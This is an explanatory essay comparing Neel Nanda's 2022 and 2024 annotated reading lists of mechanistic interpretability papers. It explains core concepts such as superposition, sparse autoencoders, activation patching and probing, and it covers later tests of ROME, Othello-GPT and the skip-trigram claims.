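# Neel Nanda's annotated lists of mechanistic interpretability papers: the 2022 and 2024 versions compared

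## The two lists and the ideas they rely on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Training sets a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and researchers try to work out from them the algorithms the network uses, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published two annotated lists of the field's papers. He posted *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (the 2022 list) on 18 October 2022 and a rewritten version, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (the 2024 list), in July 2024.

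Nanda's job changed between the two lists. He writes in *About Me* that he used to work at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, who had led the early research on circuits in image models. By the time of the 2022 list, he had left and was doing independent research. In an interview a few months later on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, mentioned that Nanda was about to join DeepMind. By July 2024 he had a team there and was also supervising newer researchers through MATS, a research training programme. Olah's influence is clear in the 2022 list, where Nanda recommends everything else Olah has written, ranks him as the best interpretability researcher in the world, and admits to being somewhat biased.

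### How each list works

Nanda wrote the 2022 list for people trying to enter the field, especially those interested in language models. He wrote it because he had benefited from hearing other researchers' unfiltered opinions when he was learning. The list has four levels of priority, and the entries within each level are in no particular order. Level one covers what mechanistic interpretability is, and level two covers its key concepts. Level three, "Expanding Understanding", is split into language models, algorithmic tasks and image circuits. Level four is a bonus section that also includes a code library and a podcast interview.

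Under many of the papers Nanda says which parts to read deeply and which to skim or skip. For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, he tells the reader to study its account of how the pieces of a language model fit together and to skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks are least worth the effort. Copies of the list differ in places. *Toy Models of Superposition* is in level one on Nanda's own site but in level two on the forum where he posted the list.

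The copy on his site also includes a note of interim additions. Nanda opens it by saying that six months have passed since he wrote the list, which would date the note to April 2023. He names 15 works that he meant to summarise properly and gives each a priority, with one work at level one, one at level two, seven at level three and six at level four. The level-one work, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, came out on 4 October 2023, almost a year after the list, so Nanda must have kept adding to the note without changing its opening line. The final version therefore reflects his opinion in October 2023 or later, and it does not show which works he chose that spring and which he added afterwards.

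For the 2024 list he dropped the levels and arranged the papers by subject: foundational work, superposition, sparse autoencoders, activation patching, narrow circuits, and "back-and-forths", in which later papers corrected an exciting earlier one. He put the most important papers in bold and those he does not consider essential in a Bonus section at the end. He wanted to help people with limited time catch up with the field as fast as possible, so he did not try to survey everything or credit the first paper on each idea. He suggests reading all of his summaries, which he thinks may be about as good as skimming the papers, and then studying in depth whatever looks exciting.

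Nanda presents both lists as personal opinion. In 2022 he warned that others in the field would disagree with some of his views. In the 2024 list he calls himself "massively biased" towards recent work and apologises for recommending so much of his own. Nine entries are noted as work from his MATS programme, and the list also includes papers from his DeepMind team. The 2024 list is therefore better evidence of what Nanda valued at the time than of what the field as a whole was doing.

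The two formats also do not match exactly, because the 2022 list ranks papers on a four-step scale, whereas the 2024 list indicates rank only with bold type and the Bonus section. Nanda later guessed that the 2024 list had taken him five to ten hours, so he may not have thought much about where to put any one minor paper.

### Inside a transformer

In both lists, Nanda assumes that readers know something about the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In 2024 he advises them to learn to code a basic one from scratch. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and the last step converts them into a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the model's weights.

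The **residual stream** at each token position is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the previous layers, as Elhage and colleagues describe it. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. A result that an early layer writes there stays available to much later layers unless something removes it. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers in this field often use, the stream is 768 numbers wide at each token position.

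An **attention head** moves information from one position to another. It does two separable jobs: it works out how much to take from each earlier position, and it works out what to copy. In symbols, the head's output at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the two weight matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads and how it writes the result. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) illustrates this with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier layers have already worked out, at the position of "Tower", that the thing in question is in Paris. A head at the position of "in" gives nearly all its attention to "Tower" and copies the location across, which raises the score of "Paris" as the next token.

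**MLP neurons** do much of the processing at a single position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is an older, simpler kind of network that transformers contain as a component. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of these neurons in each layer. Many neurons do not appear to stand for a single thing. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

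### Features, circuits and superposition

A **feature** is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". Researchers usually think of it as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Nanda admits that the term is fuzzy and that it is unclear whether a property no human could recognise should count.

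A **circuit** is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the standard small example, two attention heads continue a repeated phrase. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text, and "Harry" appears again later. At the position of "Potter", the first head records that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the other head (an induction head) finds the position with that record and raises the score of the token there, "Potter". The second head depends on the first one's output, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

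**Superposition** occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Nanda argues that GPT-2 Small's residual stream almost has to do this, because it has 768 dimensions and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The features then interfere with one another, because that many directions cannot all be at right angles.

His simplest case represents two features in one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A later step can easily read off either feature, provided they do not occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, then exactly one is present about 2% of the time and both are present only 0.01% of the time. The model gains a feature, and the two almost never interfere. Superposition therefore works well for rare features but badly for common ones.

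Two works from 2026 challenge superposition as an explanation for neurons with many meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who took part in the early image-model research, argues that the field misread its best-known evidence. He attributes such neurons in the image model InceptionV1 to faults in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in model size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons in language models are also predictable and can be described concisely. Both findings concern neurons, while the argument from vocabulary size concerns the residual stream, and Nanda's glossary already treated superposition in those two places as separate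 questions. Superposition among neurons was the leading explanation when Nanda wrote his lists, but it is now a disputed hypothesis.

### Probing and changing activations

**Activation patching** tests which components of a model cause a behaviour. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, Nanda uses two prompts that differ as little as possible: "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations from the Jordan run, then runs the Ruth prompt again with one component's activation at the name replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts from baseball towards basketball, that component carries information about which sport the person plays. Deleting components one at a time is a cruder test, because a deletion may spoil the answer only by removing the information that the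 sentence is about sport, or that it is in English. Patching preserves that information because both prompts share it.

Patching each component takes a separate run, which is slow in a large model. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect as (a_Jordan − a_Ruth) · g, where a_Jordan and a_Ruth are the component's activations in the two runs and g is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes as the activation changes in the Ruth run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the components.

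A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect some property from a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the property as present if the sum is high enough. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the board state from its activations. Linear probes could not recover which squares were black and which were white, although more complex probes could. Nanda then found that linear probes work well if the squares are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong property. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers need an intervention such as patching to show that the model uses it.

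A **steering vector** is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In an example Nanda takes from Alex Turner and colleagues, the vector is the residual stream for "I hate you" minus the residual stream for "I love you". Adding it while the model continues the harmless prompt "I went up to my friend" makes the continuation very angry. Nanda regards this as work on model internals more than as mechanistic interpretability proper, since it changes what a model does without explaining how.

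### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in superposition, a researcher needs some way to pull them apart. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a longer list of numbers f, one for each candidate feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Each row of the matrix W_enc tests x for one feature. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so b acts as a threshold: the more negative its entry for a feature, the stronger the evidence that feature needs before it switches on. The second step rebuilds the original activation from the features that are on:

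x' = W_dec f + c

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature, and c is a fixed baseline, which is what the SAE returns when every feature is off. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the following quantity small across a huge sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Without the penalty, the problem has no useful answer, because when there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them rebuild x equally well. The penalty favours combinations that use few features, and researchers hope these are the features the model itself uses.

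Bricken and colleagues also define each feature direction to have length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the columns of W_dec to match. Even so, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. If an activation consists of a single feature with strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the SAE misses the feature entirely. The top-k SAE, a later design, sets the number of active features directly by keeping the k largest values and zeroing the rest.

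*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the basic version to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and did most of their detailed analysis on a run with 4,096 features. The loss does not reward features for being interpretable to humans. The team looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for an ordinary network, but found none that satisfied them. Nine months later, in his 2024 list, Nanda called SAEs one of the field's most promising tools but still counted measuring their quality among its major open problems.

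## Which papers rose, fell, entered or left

### How to count the entries

The 2022 list has 25 entries and the 2024 list has 41. Ten works are in both, 15 are only in the 2022 list and 31 are only in the 2024 list. These counts include every work that Nanda annotates separately, but not follow-ups that he mentions only inside another work's annotation.

Besides papers, the 25 include the code library, the podcast interview with Olah, the blanket recommendation of his other writing, and OpenAI's online gallery of neurons in image models. Counting only papers would lower the 2022 total by a few, but the same ten works would still carry over to the 2024 list.

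A high rank in 2022 did little to keep an entry on the list. Of the six entries at levels one and two in the forum copy, only three are in the 2024 list. Seven of the nine at level three remained, but none of the ten at level four did.

It is harder to tell how far a paper that stayed on the list rose or fell, because the main sections of the 2024 list are not in order of priority. A fall is clear only where Nanda moved a paper to Bonus or rewrote his annotation. Unchanged annotations are weaker evidence, because he may have copied them without reconsidering them. When a reader questioned a line in the 2024 list about one of his own papers, Nanda replied that he had copied it from the older post, and he softened it. Inclusion also does not mean that he considers a paper important. He told another reader that fewer than half the papers in the 2024 list probably meet his bar for important work,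 which he called really high.

### The ten works in both lists

Four of the ten papers come from Anthropic, including *A Mathematical Framework* and *Toy Models of Superposition*. The third, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, follows how induction heads form during training. The fourth, *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, introduces an activation function (SoLU) meant to make neurons easier to interpret.

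The other six have less in common. The indirect object identification (IOI) paper, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, traces the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". ROME, by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, is a method for editing a fact stored in a model. The logit lens, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, converts the residual stream into token scores at each layer, which shows how the prediction develops. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* reports that a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset seemed to mean something else on another. Nanda's grokking project, a blog post in 2022 and a conference paper by 2024, reverse-engineers a tiny network that learned modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). *Multimodal Neurons* describes neurons in CLIP, a model of images and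 text, including one that responds to Donald Trump.

| Work | Place in 2022 | Place in 2024 | Change in the annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework* | Level 1 | Foundational Work | More praise, and a new caveat |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Level 2 (forum) or 1 (Nanda's site) | Superposition | Much more praise |
| Induction heads | Level 2 | Bonus | Says nothing important has built on it |
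| IOI | Level 3, language models | Narrow Circuits | Values the circuit, doubts the paper needs close reading |
| ROME | Level 3, language models | Back-and-forths | Now an example of a flawed method |
| SoLU | Level 3, language models | Bonus | "Not worth reading in detail" |
| Logit lens | Level 3, language models | Bonus | Almost none |
| BERT illusion | Level 3, language models | Bonus | Almost none |
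| Grokking | Level 3, algorithmic tasks | Bonus | Praises its rigour, says nothing important has built on it |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Level 3, image circuits | Bonus | Almost none |

Six of the ten are now in Bonus, but some fell further than others. The logit lens, the BERT paper and *Multimodal Neurons* fell only a little, because they were in level three, which was already for readers who had finished the essentials. Nanda barely changed his notes on them. The induction heads paper fell further. In 2022 Nanda treated it as covering one of the field's key concepts. In 2024 he still thinks everyone should know the idea, but he points out that *A Mathematical Framework* had introduced it shortly before.

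In 2024 Nanda also judges the induction heads and grokking papers by whether later work built on them, which he had not done in 2022. He writes of each that "nothing important in mech interp has properly built on this". His first list praised the grokking paper as a detailed example of reverse engineering but admitted that its techniques don't really generalise. In the second, he calls it one of the most rigorous works of its kind but still puts it in Bonus rather than the main sections. He had called it the most rigorous such work, perhaps the only rigorous one, but softened this after the researcher Jason Gross pointed to others.

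ROME fell furthest, though not into the Bonus section. In 2022 Nanda called it a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper not by Olah. In 2024 it opens the section on papers that later work corrected, and he recommends engaging deeply with its method only as a teaching exercise. His opinion of the paper's parts changed less than its placement. Even in 2022 he advised skimming the model editing and studying the causal tracing, an early form of activation patching. In 2024 he still admires the causal tracing, and activation patching has its own section.

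IOI kept a place in the main sections. Nanda calls it the classic paper on narrow circuits and says he has gained a lot from thinking about and replicating its circuit. He is less sure that the paper is worth reading closely, because he suspects its writers shaped it to get into a conference. He also no longer sees much value in further manual work of this type on small models.

### Anthropic's papers

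Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework* moved from second entry in 2022 to first in 2024, where it is the only work under "Foundational Work". Nanda now calls it an "absolute classic", though he says it somewhat overstates how completely anyone can understand tiny attention-only transformers. Elhage and colleagues had claimed that a one-layer model of this kind amounts to simple statistics about which token tends to follow the current one, either on its own or given one particular earlier token. A critic objected in the comments that this equivalence is wrong. Nanda conceded that the paper overclaims somewhat, but kept it first because he believes its way of thinking about the parts of a transformer survives the objection.

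Of the ten papers, *Toy Models of Superposition* rose most clearly. It was about a month old when Nanda posted the 2022 list, where his annotation mostly describes it and suggests it as a starting point for small projects. In the 2024 list he calls it "absolutely foundational", credits it with shaping how he thinks, and places it first in a section on superposition. In both versions, his reservation is that the paper studies only toy models. The rise is smaller when measured from the copy on Nanda's own site, where the paper was already at level one.

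In 2024, Nanda added two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. He dropped one work, Olah's short essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which he had recommended at level two as an account of what the field is for. Anthropic has five entries in 2022 and six in 2024, or seven counting Nanda's own post on attribution patching, which he mostly worked on there. Its share of the list still fell, because the list grew by 16 entries.

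The essay's absence may reflect a change in how Nanda wrote the list as much as a change in his opinion of the essay. The 2022 list has section headings without introductions and relies on the papers for most of the explanation. In 2024 Nanda opens the main technical sections with his own explanation of superposition, sparse autoencoders or activation patching. For learning sparse autoencoders and activation patching, he recommends tutorials from ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, because he thinks explanation with code teaches them far better than papers do. The number of papers he lists on a technique therefore reflects his opinion of the writing on it more than his opinion of the technique.

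### The loss of image circuits

Before Anthropic existed, Olah and others published a series of articles on the image model InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. Elhage and colleagues say they hoped to match this series for language models. Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, describes the Anthropic papers as continuing the series and *A Mathematical Framework* as the first of them to switch to language models. Eight of the 25 entries in the 2022 list are about image models or tools for studying them. Of those eight, only *Multimodal Neurons* is in the 2024 list.

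Most of these losses are easy to explain without supposing that Nanda changed his mind. He had always aimed the list mainly at people interested in language models, and in 2022 he warned that feature visualization, which generates an image to show what activates a neuron, does not really transfer to those models. He gave a similar warning about the papers on curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curved edges. Less than a year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had written that no comparable project existed for language models, so many of the best examples he could offer came from image models, but by 2024 he had plenty of others.

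That explanation works less well for two of the entries. Nanda called the curve detector research "a gold standard of what good interpretability can look like". Its researchers worked out what a family of neurons does, built artificial replacements with hand-set weights, put them into the network and compared its performance. A few months later, in his AXRP interview, he still held himself to the "extremely high standard" of actually understanding a system's internal cognition. A reader could learn that standard from an image model as well as from a language model, yet the 2024 list includes no paper as a gold standard in this sense. The closest is a paper on copy suppression, Nanda and others' study of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. He says it comes nearest to really understanding a component across all the text a model trains on, but he puts it in Bonus and adds that the analysis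 is less complete than the team had hoped.

The other is *Circuits: Zoom In*, which opened the 2022 list. Nanda recommended it for its general view that neural networks contain features people can partly understand, and that these features connect into circuits people can study. He said the image examples were only there to make this concrete. He wrote that the circuits agenda is "pretty deeply at the core of what mechanistic interpretability is", and that the field's core goal was to find circuits, build better tools for finding them and test which claims about them are true.

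The 2024 list has no statement like this, and it treats circuits as one of the field's topics rather than what defines it. Nanda begins the section on circuits by noting that such work was very popular in 2023 and has fallen somewhat out of fashion, while in the section on sparse autoencoders he writes that much of the field's frontier is there. Features are still central, but he now introduces them as directions that a model combines in its activations, as *Toy Models of Superposition* describes them. He is still excited about some work on circuits, particularly circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, automated searches and applications to real tasks.

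### What became of the interim additions

The note on Nanda's own site shows part of the change under way. Ten of its 15 items became entries in 2024: all nine that he gave priority levels one to three, but only one of the six at level four.

The exception is a paper on how GPT-2 Small handles "greater than" tasks, such as continuing "The war was fought from the year 1745 to 17" with 46 or higher. Nanda had put it at level four, but in 2024 he names it as one of his favourite successors to IOI. Three level-three items moved down into Bonus: the copy suppression paper, a paper on how models represent sentiment, and OpenAI's attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons.

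Five level-four items have no entry in 2024. One is a paper on causal mediation analysis, a term that survives only as another name for activation patching. The others are:

- *A Toy Model of Universality*, a sequel to the grokking work about how networks learn mathematical group operations
- *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a theory of why larger models perform better
- *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which looks for a model's knowledge of what is true without using labelled examples
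- a study of the circuit that a small attention-only model uses to complete Python documentation

Nanda does not explain any of these omissions. In the note he had called *Discovering Latent Knowledge* a great paper but "not really mech interp". That does not settle why he dropped it, since he says much the same about steering vectors, which have several entries in the 2024 Bonus section. Leaving out the Python study fits his doubts about more manual circuit-finding in small models, though he does not make that connection. All five papers were already at the lowest priority, so he may have dropped them without coming to think less of them.

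The note's ten items account for 11 of the 31 new entries in the 2024 list, because the note lists the Othello paper and Nanda's follow-up as one item and the 2024 list gives each its own entry. The other 20 were still to come when the note was written. They include seven of the eight entries on sparse autoencoders, all but *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Olah and academic research

Nanda's 2022 list centred on Olah, who is an author of all six entries at the top two levels. Of the 25 entries, 14 are works he wrote or co-wrote or the interview with him, compared with seven of 41 in 2024. The 2024 text doesn't name Olah or repeat the earlier praise of him. This omission is weak evidence about what Nanda thought of him by then, because Nanda usually credits papers to their first authors and Olah is often listed last. The lower count is better evidence that Nanda was now drawing on many more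 people's work.

His comments on academic research changed too. In 2022 he was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability and said he rarely found its insights useful. He listed two surveys of such work at level four, partly so that readers could check whether he was just being arrogant. When a reader asked why safety researchers dismiss the academic field, he replied that rigorous mechanistic work is hard to do and to publish. He added that many academic papers judge an explanation by whether people find it helpful, which he considered a boring measure, and that many focus too much on neat abstractions such as syntax trees. He admitted that he might be a chauvinist and that he had only skimmed one of the surveys.

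The 2024 list omits both surveys and the general verdict. Several academic groups now have entries for particular methods. *Sparse Feature Circuits* comes from Bau's group, and a method for steering models towards truthful answers comes from Kenneth Li's group at Harvard. *Distributed Alignment Search*, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find which part of an activation to patch. Nanda says Geiger thinks about the subject quite differently from him and suggests readers may benefit from engaging with Geiger's approach.

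This is a friendlier attitude to academics, but he may not have changed his mind about the research he had dismissed. ROME was partly academic work, and he loved it in 2022. The academic papers he added in 2024 look inside models and intervene on them, so more academics may have started doing the kind of research he already wanted.

### Nanda's own papers

Nanda is an author of five of the 25 entries in 2022: three Anthropic papers, the grokking project and the code library. In 2024 he is an author of 19 of 41, including nine from his MATS programme, four from his time at Anthropic and three from DeepMind. ML Anthology's index page of his publications, *Nanda, Neel*, lists ten of the 19. The rest include posts and notes that never went through a conference.

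Nanda therefore did or supervised nearly half the work on the 2024 list, which gives his topics extra weight. Of the six entries on patching, for example, two are his (*Attribution Patching* and the guide to activation patching he wrote with Stefan Heimersheim) and a third is a paper from his MATS programme. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, aimed to cover the field comprehensively because the most accessible introductions, including Nanda's, were scattered across blogs and lists.

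Nanda does not seem to have favored his own work when ranking the papers he included. It makes up 12 of the 26 entries in the main sections and seven of the 15 in Bonus, almost the same share. He says that his team's attempt to understand how models store facts failed, and that his post on attribution patching does a poor job of testing whether the approximation is good. He also left out some of his own papers, including *A Toy Model of Universality* and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2024 conference paper he wrote with Fred Zhang.

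The main changes between the lists remain when Nanda's own papers are excluded. Sparse autoencoders account for eight of the 41 entries in 2024 and four of the 22 that are not his, so their share hardly changes. None of the image-model entries dropped after 2022 was his.

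## Later tests of the older papers

In the 2024 list, Nanda warns that researchers who read too much into their evidence can easily believe an elegant hypothesis about a model, even when the hypothesis is partly or completely wrong. He thinks newcomers should study cases where this happened. His two main examples are ROME and the Othello paper, but researchers also tested or corrected several other papers he carried over from 2022.

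### Editing facts with ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a version of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model would probably fail to predict "Seattle". They then restored one internal state to its value from a normal run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

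In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name.

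They then tested this by changing the weights. An MLP layer ends with a matrix W that turns a pattern of neuron activations k (the key) into an output Wk (the value). Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the matrix as a lookup table and adds one entry. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it first finds the key k* that the tower's name produces, averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. Next it searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at that point, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally it replaces W with

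W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W' by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, so the tower's name now produces the new value. The edit shifts the output for any other key k by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k*. The edit is "rank-one" because the matrix it adds is the product of two vectors.

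The edits seemed to work very well. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one every time on the original prompts and 96.4% of the time on paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found no useful relationship between how strong a fact's causal tracing effect is at a layer and how well editing that layer changes the fact. Editing should work best where tracing effects are strongest if tracing shows where facts are stored. The paper compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already completed correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger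 tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

The gain was small partly because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

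Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found a different problem. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre could make the model say that Obama was born in Rome. The original benchmark missed this because its prompts about other subjects never mentioned the edited one. They therefore put the edited statement before each of those prompts, and the score of GPT-J edited with ROME fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the added statement itself explains some of the drop, but the edited model's drop was more than twice as large.

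In the 2024 list, Nanda writes his diagnosis in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers can look for the flaw themselves first. He thinks ROME inserts facts rather than editing them. A real edit would remove the old fact, but ROME can produce the new answer without doing so, by adding a "loud new fact" that drowns out the old one. The choice of layer then hardly matters, because the new weights only have to detect the Eiffel Tower and output "Rome". He suspects the edit also makes later attention heads focus too strongly on the tower's name, which would explain the error about Obama.

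This fits both results, although neither paper looked directly for the old fact after an edit. Hase and colleagues similarly suggested that one edited layer can override information that builds up over many others. Nanda also cites work from his MATS programme on a related illusion. Suppose one direction in a layer tracks a fact but affects nothing, while another could affect the answer but normally stays constant. Their sum both tracks the fact and affects the answer, so intervening along it changes the answer even though the model never used that direction. Nanda says such directions will exist in any MLP layer before the heads that retrieve the fact.

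These results don't refute causal tracing as a way to find where information is present. Hase and colleagues credit it with pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average. Nanda says it significantly influenced the field.

### Othello and the linear hypothesis

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) challenged an assumption behind much of the field, that models represent features as directions. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal Othello games, giving it only the sequence of moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20.4%, compared with as low as 1.7% for probes with one hidden layer. When the researchers altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a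 different board, the model's predictions changed to moves legal on that board. The model therefore seemed to use a non-linear representation of the board.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that these techniques were too powerful, because a flexible probe can compute a feature that the model itself does not represent. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move, which led him to think in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of colours.

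To see why this defeats a probe for colour, suppose the model stores one number for the square F5: +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A disc stays on F5 for two successive moves without being flipped:

| Player to move | Disc on F5 | Stored number | Is it black? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | Yes |
| White | Black | −1 | Yes |
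| Black | White | −1 | No |
| White | White | +1 | No |

Each value of the stored number can go with either colour, so no threshold on it can separate black from white. Giving a linear probe a second number for whose turn it is does not help, because no weighted sum of the two numbers works in all four cases. A non-linear probe can combine them, and Nanda guessed that the original probe had learned to do this. When he trained a linear probe only on moves where black was to play, it was nearly perfect, and it transferred reasonably well to white's moves once he flipped its answers.

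Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more systematically. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The lower figure is roughly what a probe would get by identifying the empty squares and choosing the colour of the rest at random. To change a disc's owner, they added a vector to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention.

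Nanda regards this as strong evidence because the linear hypothesis could have failed. Before learning the result, Chris Olah predicted that the probe was working on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, expected a truly non-linear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear, player-relative representation of the board in a separately trained Othello model, and even in one with a single layer.

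The evidence still comes from a small model playing a simple game, and the board representation does not explain everything that model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the full board. They suggest it has a shortcut for nearly full boards, when most empty squares are legal moves.

### Skip-trigrams and SoLU

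The dispute over *A Mathematical Framework* was about what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current word is 'in', make 'mind' more likely". They argued that one could read these rules directly from the weights of a one-layer, attention-only transformer.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the critic to whom Nanda made his concession, gave a counterexample with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Let s_A be the amount by which an earlier A favours T over F, and define s_B, s_C and s_D in the same way. Skip-trigrams simply add up, so getting all four strings right requires

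s_A + s_C > 0 and s_B + s_D > 0, but s_A + s_D < 0 and s_B + s_C < 0

The first pair requires the sum of all four numbers to be positive and the second requires it to be negative, which is impossible. The constant effect of Q does not remove this contradiction.

A one-layer transformer with two attention heads can solve the task. If the string contains B, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second letter and writes T for C or F for D. The second head does the reverse, writing nothing for strings that start with A and, for the others, F for C or T for D. This works because each head has a fixed total of attention, so attending to B takes attention away from C or D. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned this dependence in a footnote but did not account for it in their main claim.

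One of the paper's co-authors replied that skip-trigrams were still the right units, but that they compete for attention, much as proteins compete to bind to a molecule. He admitted he had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. Even on his account, each rule cannot be read off separately. When participants in a Redwood training programme checked real one-layer models, they found that bigrams and skip-trigrams described them somewhat but not excellently.

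Nanda defended keeping the paper first, and gave induction heads as an example of what readers can still learn from it. He said the idealised version shows what kind of algorithm attention can carry out, even if real heads do not follow it exactly. Shlegeris agreed that the idealised version was worth thinking through, but said readers should know that it accounts for little of what those heads actually do.

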